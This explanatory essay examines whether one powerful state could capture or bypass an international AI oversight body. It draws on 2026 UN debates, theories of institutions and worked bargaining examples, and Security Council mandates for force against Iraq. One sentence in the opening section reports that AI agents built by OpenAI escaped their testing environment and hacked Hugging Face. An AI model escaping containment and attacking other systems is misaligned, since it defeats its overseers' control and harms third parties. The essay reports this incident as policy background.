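# Whether one state can capture or bypass an international oversight body for AI

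## What an AI oversight body would do, and what capture and bypass mean

An international oversight body for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an organisation of states that sets safety standards for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and checks that states and companies follow them. No body with those powers exists yet. In September 2026 governments argued over the idea at the United Nations (UN), disagreeing partly about whether AI needs international rules at all. Another difficulty is that a single strong state might capture such a body, taking control of it for its own ends, or bypass it, carrying on as if it did not exist.

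### The dispute of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Their most far-reaching request is for UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stricter rules begin to apply, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. The statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds,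 as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), so governments would still have to negotiate all of that.

The list on the Finnish president's website, dated 21 September, has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) was on the list. The statement remains open to other leaders, so the number of signatories can change. Støre and Stubb held an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Inteligența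 Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026). Leaders from 31 countries took part, and Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reported that experts from interested states would go on to discuss possible international mechanisms.

The Security Council, the fifteen-member UN organ responsible for peace and security, took up the subject on 23 September at a meeting called by France, which held the Council's presidency. It was the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring the technology under the Council's remit. The subject had become more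 urgent in July, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Council that his government would not accept a "globalist scheme of control" over superintelligence, the Trump administration's new word for AI. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he added, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices that help states build capacity at home, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Kratsios had already rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at a Council meeting a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

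The refusal does not extend to every agreement. Days after the meeting, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a hotline through which each country can alert the other to high-risk AI incidents. Trump wanted nothing deeper, and The Irish Times quotes his reason: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." Unlike an inspectorate, a hotline leaves each government free to decide what to report and what to build.

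China took the other side, at least in principle. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, urged states to form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also criticised "exclusive small circles" in technology, referring to an American effort to make Western chip and AI supply chains less dependent on China. According to the dpa-AFX report *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he added that AI should not become a game for rich countries. However, China had not signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement, and Fu's reported remarks concern strategies, governance and technical standards. Supporting a framework does not amount to agreeing to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese laboratories.

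Other members took positions between these two. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported for the Chinese state news agency that France's foreign minister urged states to write common rules and build a global mechanism within the UN. They also reported that Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue to rest on consensus among governments.

The companies' leaders were more favourable to international rules than the American government was. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). He said no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to "impose their worldview on everyone else" (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral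 AI control*). He added that anyone who claims to be AI's only trustworthy steward could use that belief "to justify almost anything else" (Legit.ng, *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence*, 2026). Altman was talking about control of models, but his worry also applies to oversight, since a state that controlled the body judging everyone's models could back its claim to stewardship with the standing of an international organisation.

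### What there would be to control

How much a state could gain from controlling an AI body depends on what the body does. The most modest version would convene governments and pass on information. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. A state that controlled even this kind of body could influence which accidents the world hears about by defining "incident", and could see reports of weaknesses in other countries' systems before others did.

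Standards matter more. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman called for common ways of measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are, and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wanted global standards for testing whether models might escape control or help with misuse. Such tests have commercial and military consequences, even though they look technical. If crossing a threshold brings delays and inspections, the choice of what to measure and where to draw the line determines whose models are kept off the market for longer.

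Verification is the most sensitive of these tasks. It means checking, by inspection, measurement or records, that a state or company has done what it promised. Amodei proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, alongside narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Inspectors would need to see data centres, training records and perhaps the models themselves. They would therefore hold secrets that rival governments want, and their reports could show publicly that a state had broken its promises. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for "credible and independent oversight" in his speech to the General Assembly, which The Journal covered in *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. Independence is hardest to protect in verification because the states with the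 most expertise to lend an inspectorate are also the ones it would most need to inspect.

A stronger body could also license large training runs, or permit its members to cut off chip supplies to a state that broke the rules. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian statement do not ask for such powers. If governments ever granted them, the body would issue authorisations, which are formal decisions by an international body to permit acts that would otherwise be unlawful or contested. A state that can cite an authorisation gains cover, meaning legal and political protection. Its lawyers can answer the charge of illegality, and hesitant allies have a reason to go along.

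### Capture and bypass

Capture means that one state gains lasting control over what an international body decides, finds or publishes, while the body still appears to act for all its members. Suppose an AI body inspects every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. One member's companies have learned to get the same results with less training by using more computing power when the model runs. That member pays most of the budget and lends most of the technical staff, and every year it makes sure that the threshold counts only training. The body therefore inspects its rivals' models but not its own companies' models, and every report is still issued in the name of all the members.

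The definition includes "lasting" because large states influence almost every organisation they belong to. A state that wins an argument about one threshold has not captured the body if others can win the next one. The word "appears" excludes organisations that a state openly runs as its own instrument. Such an organisation may be useful to that state, but it gives the state little cover, because other governments can see who makes the decisions.

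Bypass means that a state acts without the body's approval, against its decision, or after leaving it. In the same imaginary world, a government declares nine data centres to the inspectors and secretly trains its strongest model in a tenth. The inspectors' reports on the nine are accurate but omit the tenth. Better detection would help against this kind of bypass because it depends on secrecy. A government could also openly announce the training run in defiance of the other states, or withdraw from the treaty before starting it. Better detection would not help in those cases, and the outcome would depend on whether other states were able and willing to penalise the government.

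Capture and bypass are connected through what political scientists call the outside option, which is what a state can achieve by acting alone if the body refuses it or asks too much. Trump was describing an outside option when he spoke of "leading by a lot". A state in that position may see no need to capture an oversight body. Its threat to stay out may also be enough to shape the body's rules in its favour before anyone has signed them.

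Capture takes two forms. A state has captured a body by control when it can get the decisions and findings it wants, and by blocking when it can reliably stop those it does not want. Control usually takes a lot of work, through votes, money, staff or a hold on information that others depend on. A single vote can be enough for blocking if the rules give the state a veto, the power of one member to stop a decision alone. Outsiders can at least examine the one-sided decisions that control produces, but blocking leaves them less to examine because the inspections never happen and nobody writes the reports.

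This matters for design because a rule that prevents one form can make the other easier. If an AI body decides by majority, no single member can block its decisions, but a state that many others depend on may be able to assemble a majority. If it decides by consensus, no member can push a decision through alone, but any member can stop one. When Chinese and Russian diplomats ask for consensus, they may mean only that a framework should have broad support at the start. If they mean that every member must agree to each later decision, any large AI power could keep the body away from its own laboratories while remaining a member.

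### The law that later arguments rest on

A treaty binds only the governments that join it, and many treaties let members leave after giving notice. The American refusal would not prevent other states from founding an AI body, but the body's inspectors would have no right to enter a laboratory in California without American consent. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are American companies.

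The Security Council is the main exception. States agree to carry out the Council's decisions when they join the UN, so measures it imposes under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace, bind even states that had no say in them. Except on procedural matters, a decision needs at least nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member, though permanent members may abstain. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either could veto mandatory AI inspections of itself or any other state.

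The rules on force are stricter still. Under the Charter, a state may not use force against another state. The two accepted exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and action authorised by the Council. Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence can begin. Many accept that a state may act when an attack is imminent, but few support striking at a danger that is merely foreseeable. A government that bombed a foreign data centre because the model inside might one day become dangerous would have a weak claim to self-defence, so it would have good reason to want the Council's authorisation.

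The UN Security Council has no army and relies on willing states. Its resolutions usually authorize them to use "all necessary means", which diplomats understand to include force, although the phrase does not appear in the UN Charter. The phrase does not limit the means, so any limits of time, place or purpose have to come from the rest of the mandate, the text that sets out the tasks and powers of those who act. An AI body founded by treaty could not authorize force against a state that had never agreed to the treaty. Its findings could still influence the Council, because a government that wanted to strike would have a stronger case if inspectors had already reported a forbidden training run. Control over findings can therefore be valuable to a state even when the inspectorate cannot punish anyone.

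### Where the evidence comes from

No AI inspectorate exists yet, so nobody can observe the capture of one. Recent organisations and proposals, including the UN's scientific panel and the China-promoted World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), mostly concern advice, study and cooperation. Their founding rules are direct evidence of who could control or block them, but not of how a powerful state behaves when an international body tries to stop it from doing something it badly wants to do.

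Researchers have to look elsewhere for that. Theorists have tried to explain why strong states seek approval when they could act without it. Diplomatic records show how governments won mandates for force from the Security Council and then stretched them, and how the Council has entrusted a task in Gaza to a body it does not control. Weapons inspectorates are closer to the AI case because they had to judge secret programmes while states pressed them for a particular answer. Several AI proposals are modelled on one of them, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Statistical studies compare many decisions, and survey experiments test whether acting without approval reduces public support for a government. Existing organisations have also tried safeguards against domination by one member, with mixed results.

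Not all of this carries over to AI. Nuclear inspectors look for material that is hard to make and hide, whereas a finished AI model is a file that someone can copy, although the chips and data centres behind it are large and physical. Private companies build frontier models, while armies fight the wars that the Council authorises. Thresholds for AI may also go out of date within months. The older cases are therefore a better guide to what powerful states want from international bodies and how they pursue it than to whether inspectors could catch a hidden training run.

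## Theories of why powerful states seek approval and when they act without it

States strong enough to act alone often ask an international body for permission, even though they then have to explain their plans, wait for an answer and perhaps change the plans to get approval. Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, an article on why states use force through international organisations, notes that the United States won the endorsement of the Security Council or of NATO, the Western military alliance, for nearly every intervention it made between 1990 and the early 2000s. The Council passed more than 200 resolutions under Chapter VII between 1990 and 2004, compared with seven during the Cold War. Political scientists disagree about what strong states get in return, and the answer affects when such a state would bypass an AI oversight body and when it would prefer to capture it.

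### Institutions and the balance of power

The most sceptical answer is that strong states give up very little, because they wrote the rules. Mearsheimer (1994) argues for this in *The False Promise of International Institutions* on the basis of realism, which rests on five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some means of attacking others, no state can be certain what the others intend, each wants above all to survive, and each plans rationally for its survival. None of these assumptions alone makes states aggressive, but Mearsheimer argues that together they lead states to fear each other, rely on themselves and seek as much power as they can relative to their rivals.

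Agreements are hard to reach in such a world because a state may fear that the other side will cheat, or may refuse a deal that would benefit it if a rival would benefit more (a concern for relative gains). Realists still expect some cooperation, such as the arms control treaties of the Cold War, when a deal roughly matches the distribution of power and addresses the fear of cheating. However, they expect the strongest states to shape institutions to keep or enlarge their share of power. Mearsheimer describes NATO as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, and credits the balance of power, rather than the alliance, with keeping the peace in Europe. If this is right, an AI body founded by the strongest states would suit them from the start, so nobody would need to capture it later.

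In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) agree with Mearsheimer that states are self-interested and that nobody can force them to keep agreements, but they deny that institutions therefore make no difference. They argue that governments commit money and reputation to NATO and the European Union, which would be hard to explain if these organisations had no effect. They also point out that Mearsheimer had expected NATO to weaken once the Soviet threat was gone, whereas by 1995 it was preparing to take in new members. In their view, institutions matter in combination with power, so two situations with the same distribution of power and the same interests can have different outcomes because an institution exists in one of them.

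They give two reasons why it might. A state that knows little about its rivals has to plan for the worst, which is expensive, so reliable information is valuable even to a realist. Also, several agreements would often leave every state better off, but each state prefers a different one, and an institution can make one prominent enough for all to settle on. Ruggie, in another reply to Mearsheimer, adds that American policymakers after 1945 wanted institutions for their own sake as well as power, and pursued the UN, NATO and European unification against realist opposition. That is good evidence of what they wanted, but weaker evidence that the institutions later restrained the United States.

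Both theories fit cases where an institution and its strongest member want the same thing. They differ when the strong state accepts a decision it would not have made alone, so those cases can help distinguish them. Keohane and Martin cite work by Duncan Snidal, who found that concerns about relative gains rarely prevent cooperation when the total gains are large or more than two states are involved. Frontier AI does not fit these conditions neatly. Many countries have a stake in it, but the United States and China are well ahead of the others, and each has reason to fear that the other could turn an advantage in AI into a military one.

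### The outside option, with numbers

*Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) uses game theory to study how a superpower bargains with veto-holding states that want something different. A superpower that threatens to act outside the Council, alone or with an ally, can win agreements that those states would otherwise veto, but it usually has to settle for less than it wanted.

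A simple calculation helps to explain both results. Suppose an action is worth 10 to a state. Spending, lost cooperation and retaliation reduce that value by 8 if the state acts alone and by 5 if it has authorisation. The state gains 2 by acting alone and 5 by acting with approval, so approval is worth 3. Now suppose the other members attach conditions to their approval, such as a time limit or outside observers. If the conditions reduce the state's gain by 2, it accepts them, because the remaining gain of 3 is still better than acting alone. If they reduce it by 4, only 1 remains, and the state acts alone.

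The other members can also work out that if they refuse, the state will go ahead without any conditions. Members who dislike the action may therefore vote for a limited version, since that is the best outcome still available to them. The state's outside option, its ability to act alone, turns a likely veto into an agreement, though the state must accept conditions and so does not get everything it wants.

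If the action is worth only 7, acting alone would leave the state worse off by 1, so the body can stop the action by refusing approval. Members then no longer need to approve something they dislike in order to limit it. If the cost of acting alone falls to 5.5, approval is worth only 0.5 to the state, and the body has almost no influence over the state even when the action is worth just 7.

| Worth of the action | Cost alone | Cost with approval | Gain from acting alone | Costliest conditions accepted | If the body refuses |
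|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 | The state acts alone |
| 7 | 8 | 5 | −1 | 2 | The state gives up |
| 10 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | The state acts alone |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | The state acts alone |

An oversight body's power to stop an action differs from its power to impose demanding conditions on it. Suppose a state values an action at 7 and would lose 8 by acting alone or 5 by acting with approval. The body can stop the action by refusing approval, but any conditions it imposes can take away no more than 2, because beyond that the state would rather do nothing. If the state values the action at 10, the body can impose conditions that take away up to 3 but cannot stop the action. To influence a determined government, the body may therefore have to bargain over how the government acts, since it cannot prevent the action.

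The model does not explain why a state faces greater penalties when it acts alone. Someone has to impose the extra penalties, and an oversight body without an army or a treasury cannot do so by itself.

### Where the value of cover comes from

Thompson argues that strong states seek approval because it gives other countries information. Governments that feel threatened by a strong state can retaliate at once or withhold cooperation on other matters for years. An American policymaker told Thompson that the 1998 bombing of a chemical plant in Sudan, which the United States carried out alone, had "aggravated bilateral relationships all over the place". A strong state therefore has a reason to show that its aims are limited, but its own assurances are not very convincing, because a state with larger ambitions would give the same ones.

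A state that goes through an international body is more convincing because it gives up time and some freedom of action, has to bargain with the other members, and exposes its conduct to scrutiny. Thompson argues that a government planning to dominate a region would be unwilling to accept these burdens, so foreign leaders can infer something about the intentions of a government that does.

Foreign publics need different information. Most people know little about a distant conflict and have no reason to study it, but they may still object when their own government supports a war. They can use approval from a body with varied members as a shortcut, since it suggests that the action serves more than one country's interests. Leaders of these countries can then offer help at less political risk. Thompson supports this with a case study of the Gulf War of 1990–91, though the article acknowledges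 that its evidence about publics is indirect.

Approval can reveal more or less depending on who gives it. Thompson borrows this point from research on the US Congress, where a committee with diverse and representative members gives the full chamber more credible information than one made up of enthusiasts. Like-minded allies are likely to agree anyway, so their approval reveals little. The Security Council's approval reveals more because its members come from different regions and some are rivals of the state that is asking.

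Capturing an oversight body can make its approval less useful to the state that controls it. Suppose foreign governments think that half of all proposed interventions have limited aims and half have aggressive ones. A diverse body approves 80% of the limited ones and 20% of the aggressive ones, so its approval raises the chance that a plan's aims are limited from 50% to 80%. If one state takes control and the body approves everything that state proposes, the chance stays at 50%, and approval gives no information about its aims to anyone who knows about the control. A state that captures a body to make its interventions look acceptable therefore has to hide its control or use it rarely enough that approval is still evidence of limited aims.

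An older explanation is that approval confers legitimacy because people think the Council has the right to decide, so they support the actions it authorises. Thompson objects that, if this were so, close-knit organisations with shared values would carry the most weight, but the Council carries more even though its members share hardly any values. Thompson also read 325 pages of Council speeches on Iraq from 1990 and found only one approving use of "legitimate" or "legitimacy" for the Council or its resolutions. This word count is weak evidence, since a diplomat who invokes the will of the international community may be appealing to legitimacy without using the word. Thompson accepts that both motives probably influence publics.

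Other political scientists see the Council as an agreed limit on power. Many governments would like to resist a superpower that goes too far, but resisting is dangerous unless enough others join in, and governments may disagree about what counts as too far. A Council vote gives them a common limit. If a state uses force after the Council has refused approval, every government knows that the others have seen the same breach. This works even if the Council is unwise or biased, as long as its members expect each other to treat its decisions as the limit. On this view, the more resistance a state would face for acting after a refusal, the more valuable approval is to it. If a state defies the Council without penalty, the next violation becomes less risky.

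These accounts lead to different advice for an AI body. If approval works by informing people, the body needs diverse members and technical competence, and a finding by respected scientists might influence people even without a vote. If approval works by setting a shared limit for states to enforce, the states able to impose penalties have to support the decision, and even an excellent report would not restrain anyone if those states ignored it.

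### Joining on someone else's terms

Strong states can also use their outside option before an oversight body exists, when governments decide whether to found one and on what terms. Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) questions the common view that institutions form only when they benefit every member. Gruber argues that some members lose but stay because the winners have "go-it-alone power". The winners would still benefit if the losers left, so the losers cannot stop the arrangement by leaving. The book's main cases are European monetary union and NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico.

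Suppose a country's position is worth 5 before its neighbours form a bloc. Once the bloc exists, its position is worth 3 if it stays outside and 4 if it joins. The country joins voluntarily but ends up worse off than before the bloc formed, and a treaty register would record only its consent.

Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, his review of Gruber's book, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions even when joining goes against balance-of-power thinking. He disagrees with Gruber about why institutions have grown and why states balance, or join forces against the strongest state, less than they used to. Whether states balance matters for AI. A state with the best models and chips could set up a body with its allies and give only members access to its technology. Other countries might join on its terms, as Gruber's argument would suggest, or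 they might turn to its main rival for a slightly worse supply. The leading state can most easily act alone when excluded countries have no other supplier.

### Control that the rules do not show

States with equal votes can still have unequal influence. The political scientist Randall Stone developed a theory of informal governance to explain why strong states accept formal rules that seem to give them too little power. In his account, the written rules share power widely enough for weaker states to join, but members also have an unwritten understanding that the strongest state may override the usual procedure when its vital interests are at stake. It might do so through private contacts with senior staff or by seeing proposals early. Weaker members tolerate this because it happens rarely and the organisation is worth more to them with the strong state inside. The strong state holds back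 at other times because each override makes the organisation less valuable to every member, including itself.

Stone's theory predicts that an organisation will follow its rules in ordinary times and bend them in emergencies. An observer who counted votes or examined a hundred routine decisions might therefore find no sign of control. This complicates the definition of capture as lasting control. A state that intervenes twice in ten years does not control most of what the body does, but it has lasting control over the decisions it cares about if it can reliably intervene in them.

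Stone worked mainly on economic organisations such as the International Monetary Fund, where an emergency may mean that an ally needs a loan on easy terms. The other members can tolerate this and adjust afterwards. In AI, even if overrides were rare, a single one might let a leading state complete the training run that the body existed to prevent.

An organisation's staff can be an obstacle to this kind of control. Principal-agent theory studies what happens when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who may have different aims. In an international organisation, the member states are the principals and the secretariat (the permanent staff, including its head) is the agent. Thompson lists several reasons to delegate: to settle collective decisions, to make promises credible, to save work and to obtain information. In exchange, the members accept some loss of control,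 since they rely on the staff for expertise they lack and so cannot check everything the staff do.

A secretariat gains independence from disagreement among the members as well as from knowledge. For example, one powerful member might want AI inspections set at 3 on a scale of strictness while another wants 7, and both have to agree before anyone can overrule the staff. The secretariat can then choose any level between 3 and 7 and keep it, because every change would make one of the two members worse off. If it chose 9, both would prefer to bring it down to 7. If the two members came to want the same level, the secretariat would lose this freedom.

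A secretariat would also lose its freedom to act if one member could punish it alone. A state that pays half the budget, or lends analysts nobody else can replace, can make the staff cautious without the other members' agreement. The theory therefore predicts that a secretariat has the most freedom when its strongest members disagree and its resources come from many sources. An AI secretariat might start out depending on a few members for both money and knowledge. Principal-agent theory usually assumes that the agent knows more than the principal, but AI inspectors might have to borrow experts from the states they inspect. Thompson also doubts that many international institutions resemble large, autonomous bureaucracies, and prefers to compare them to committees of members. Findings about independent domestic agencies may therefore not apply to international bodies.

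### What a large AI lead would change

Suppose one country is well ahead in AI and wants to train a model beyond the limits other states have agreed to. Its lead could change every number in the worked example.

The action is worth more if being first brings a lasting military or economic advantage. If it were worth 20 instead of 10, a state would go ahead despite any penalty the other states could plausibly impose. However, a secure lead can make a single training run less valuable, so the danger to an oversight body may be greatest when the race is close. A government three years ahead loses little by waiting six months for approval, whereas one four months ahead might lose its position.

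The effect on how much the leader loses by acting alone is also uncertain. Countries that depend on its models and chips have a reason not to punish it, which could reduce the loss from 8 towards 5.5. Fear of the leader pushes the loss up. Thompson's account implies that a state whose power alarms others has more need to reassure them, because they may otherwise restrict its trade, refuse to help it or build up their own forces. Dependence probably matters more for small states with no other supplier, and fear for rivals strong enough to act on it.

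Seeking approval may become less attractive if it requires inspectors to enter laboratories, because the leading state would risk exposing the methods that keep it ahead. Suppose this risk raises the state's losses from acting with approval from 5 to 7. Cover is then worth 1 instead of 3, although nobody has become more willing to forgive unauthorised action.

An AI body would have more influence over a leading state if it offered something the state could not obtain alone. The obvious candidate is inspection of its rivals, which follows directly from Keohane and Martin's argument about information. When President Trump said that the United States was "leading by a lot", his estimate depended partly on work hidden in other countries. If reliable inspection of rivals is worth 2 to the leader, and only members in good standing receive the results, then the approved route in the original example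 yields 7 instead of 5, and the leader will accept conditions that reduce its payoff by up to 5. Even when the penalty for acting alone is only 5.5, it will accept a reduction of up to 2.5, five times as much as before.

Two things could remove this incentive. If the body published everything, a state could leave and still read the reports, so the benefit would no longer give it a reason to stay. A rival is also unlikely to admit inspectors unless they inspect the leader too. The leader's added loss of secrecy, valued at 2, would then cancel its gain of 2. Mearsheimer's point about relative gains strengthens this second objection, since a follower can usually learn more from the leader's laboratories than the leader can learn from the follower's. Inspection helps to keep a leading state in the body only if inspectors can confirm what it needs to know about its rivals while seeing much less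 of its own work, for instance by checking how chips are used without examining the models.

### Repeated dealings and the cost of leaving

Most of the hopeful theories assume that states will deal with each other repeatedly. A government keeps an inconvenient promise because breaking it would mean losing other states' cooperation later. The usual model is the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each side does best by cheating while the other cooperates, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat.

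Suppose two states each gain 3 in every round in which both keep an AI agreement. A state that cheats gains 5 in that round, but the agreement then collapses and both gain 1 in every later round. Let *w* be the value a state places on a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total, and cheating is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping it is at least as good whenever *w* is 0.5 or more, so moderately patient states can cooperate without anyone to enforce the rules.

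That result depends on the victim's ability to retaliate. Mearsheimer, drawing on Charles Lipson, notes that betrayal in military affairs can be so quick and decisive that the victim gets no next round. Let *q* be the chance that cheating produces such a lead, after which the cheater collects 5 in every round. The minimum value of *w* becomes 0.5/(1 − *q*). If the chance of a decisive lead is one in four, a state must value the next round at least two-thirds as much as the present one to keep the agreement. If the chance is one in two, the minimum is 1, so no state that discounts the future at all would keep it.

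Institutionalists reply that inspection can give the victim early warning, so it can respond before the lead becomes decisive. They add that states can link AI to other issues, so a country that has fallen behind in AI can still retaliate through trade or by withholding chipmaking equipment. Both measures lower *q*, but neither works once the leader no longer needs anything the others have. The argument for repeated dealings is therefore fairly strong for incident reports and testing standards, where cheating brings modest gains, and weakest for limits on the most powerful models.

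The worked example also assumed that everyone knew the cost of acting alone. In practice the other members have to guess it. Suppose they think it is either 8 or 12, for an action worth 10. If the cost is 12, the state would lose by acting alone and will accept conditions costing up to 5. If it is 8, the state will accept no more than 3. A state whose cost is 12 has an incentive to pretend that it is 8, so members who suspect a bluff may demand conditions costing 4. A state with a cost of 12 then accepts, but a state with a cost of 8 walks away, even though conditions costing 2 would have suited both sides. A state can therefore end up bypassing the body because the other members misjudged its cost, even if no state wanted that at the start.

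The cost of acting alone can change after states sign an agreement. A leading state might sincerely accept conditions costing 2 when acting alone costs 8, then find two years later that its lead has reduced the cost of acting alone to 5.5. It would then tolerate conditions costing only 0.5, unless membership brought it other benefits. If its lead shrinks instead, it may tolerate more demanding conditions. Thompson cites G. John Ikenberry's argument that powerful states sometimes bind themselves through institutions because this makes others less afraid of domination, and so makes order easier to maintain. A government that expects rivals to catch up has a further reason to accept limits early, since the same limits will later apply to them. Its willingness would depend on its expectations for the next few years, which other governments can observe less well than any other part of its calculation.

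## How Security Council mandates for force were won, stretched and set aside

Strong states have long bargained for the UN Security Council's approval to use force, and much of that record concerns the United States and Iraq. The United States obtained permission to use force against Iraq in 1990, relied on it for a decade, and went to war in 2003 when the Council would not vote for force again. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without permission. In 2011 it had permission to protect civilians in Libya, but it also helped to overthrow the government. Lawyers still argue about these wars, partly because Russia has cited them in defence of its own.

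### Winning resolution 678

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the Security Council demanded in resolution 660 that it withdraw. By the autumn the United States wanted the Council's permission to drive the Iraqi army out. China and the Soviet Union could each have vetoed that, so American diplomats bargained with them. They promised China relief from sanctions and a White House reception for its foreign minister, and China abstained. They also secured a Saudi commitment of $1 billion to help the Soviet Union through the winter, and the Soviet Union voted in favour. With smaller members of the Council, they used a mixture of economic offers and threats.

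The Council adopted resolution 678 on 29 November 1990 by twelve votes to two, with Cuba and Yemen against. American diplomats told Yemeni officials that this was "the most expensive no vote you ever cast". The United States cut off more than $70 million in aid, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund halted their programmes in Yemen, and Saudi Arabia expelled Yemeni workers. These measures came too late to change Yemen's vote, but they were a warning to later Council members of what might follow a no vote. Yemen could be an exception, so statistics are needed to show whether aid generally follows votes.

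The United States had great influence over this vote, but it had not captured the Council. It needed Soviet and Chinese consent and had to pay for it, and both countries could still refuse the next request. The payments make the vote less informative in Thompson's sense, since a member that votes yes in return for aid reveals less about the plan's aims than one that votes yes without it. The vote still carried some information, because the Soviet Union would probably not have accepted $1 billion to approve an American conquest of the Gulf.

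The resolution set few limits on the use of force. It authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991, both to carry out resolution 660 and later resolutions on the subject and to restore peace and security "in the area". The Council set no end date, named no commander, and asked only that states keep it informed. Burns Weston, an American international lawyer, called this a "dubious precedent" because the Council had let the United States manage the war without making it accountable to the UN. To end the authority explicitly, the Council would have needed a new resolution, which the United States or the United Kingdom could have vetoed.

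An American-led coalition freed Kuwait by the end of February 1991. In April the Council set the terms of a ceasefire in resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection. The resolution did not specify whether states could resume the war if Iraq broke the terms. When British forces took part in attacks on Iraq in January 1993 and December 1998, the British government argued that Iraqi breaches had revived the authority in resolution 678. Both times the Council had recently condemned Iraq's conduct but had not authorised a new attack.

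### The gaps in resolution 1441

By 2002 President George W. Bush wanted to remove Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, was willing to help but wanted international support. The American government first proposed that the Council authorise force in advance, in case Iraq committed further violations. France and Russia wanted the Council to decide about force only after a violation. On 8 November all fifteen members voted for resolution 1441, which did not settle the disagreement.

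In that resolution the Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, offered it a final opportunity to comply and recalled its warnings of "serious consequences". It decided that false declarations and any failure to cooperate would amount to a further material breach, to be reported to the Council "for assessment". The Council would then meet to "consider the situation". The resolution did not settle who would declare a breach or whether war required another vote. Diplomats left these gaps on purpose, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry under John Chilcot that reported in 2016, because they needed wording that the United States, France and Russia could all accept.

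British ministers noticed the problem within days. The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told Peter Goldsmith, who as Attorney General was the government's chief legal adviser, that the Council was telling Iraq to "comply or else". Goldsmith replied that the question was who would decide the "or else", according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*.

In November the ambiguity suited almost every government, because each could describe the resolution at home in its own way. The United States said that nothing in it stopped states from enforcing the Council's resolutions, while Mexico and Ireland said that force would need a further decision. The resolution passed by fifteen votes to none, but there was less support for a war than that result suggested.

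### The argument that an old permission had revived

The Attorney-General (2003) sent Blair his formal advice on 7 March. Goldsmith ruled out self-defence, and saw no reason to invoke the disputed exception for preventing a humanitarian catastrophe. That left authorisation by the Council. Since the Council had not expressly permitted force in resolution 1441, the argument had to go back to 1990:

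1. In resolution 678 the Council authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area.
2. In resolution 687 the Council suspended that authority on condition that Iraq disarmed. It did not end the authority then or later.
3. If Iraq breaks the terms seriously enough to destroy the basis of the ceasefire, the authority revives.
4. In resolution 1441 the Council found Iraq in material breach, a phrase that signalled a breach of this seriousness. The offer of a final opportunity held back the consequences.
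5. The Council also decided in advance that false statements or a failure to cooperate fully would be a further material breach.
6. After a report of such a breach, the Council had to "consider" the situation. It did not have to "decide" anything, and the other members had rejected French and Russian proposals to require a decision.
7. Once the Council had met, states could therefore use force under resolution 678, even if the meeting ended without agreement.

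The argument depended heavily on who could judge whether Iraq had broken the terms. The American government held that a breach was an objective fact any state could establish for itself, but Goldsmith knew of no other government that agreed. Britain had always held that only the Council could decide this, since the Council had set the terms. Britain therefore had to claim that the Council had already judged Iraq's conduct when it met in November 2002, before the conduct took place.

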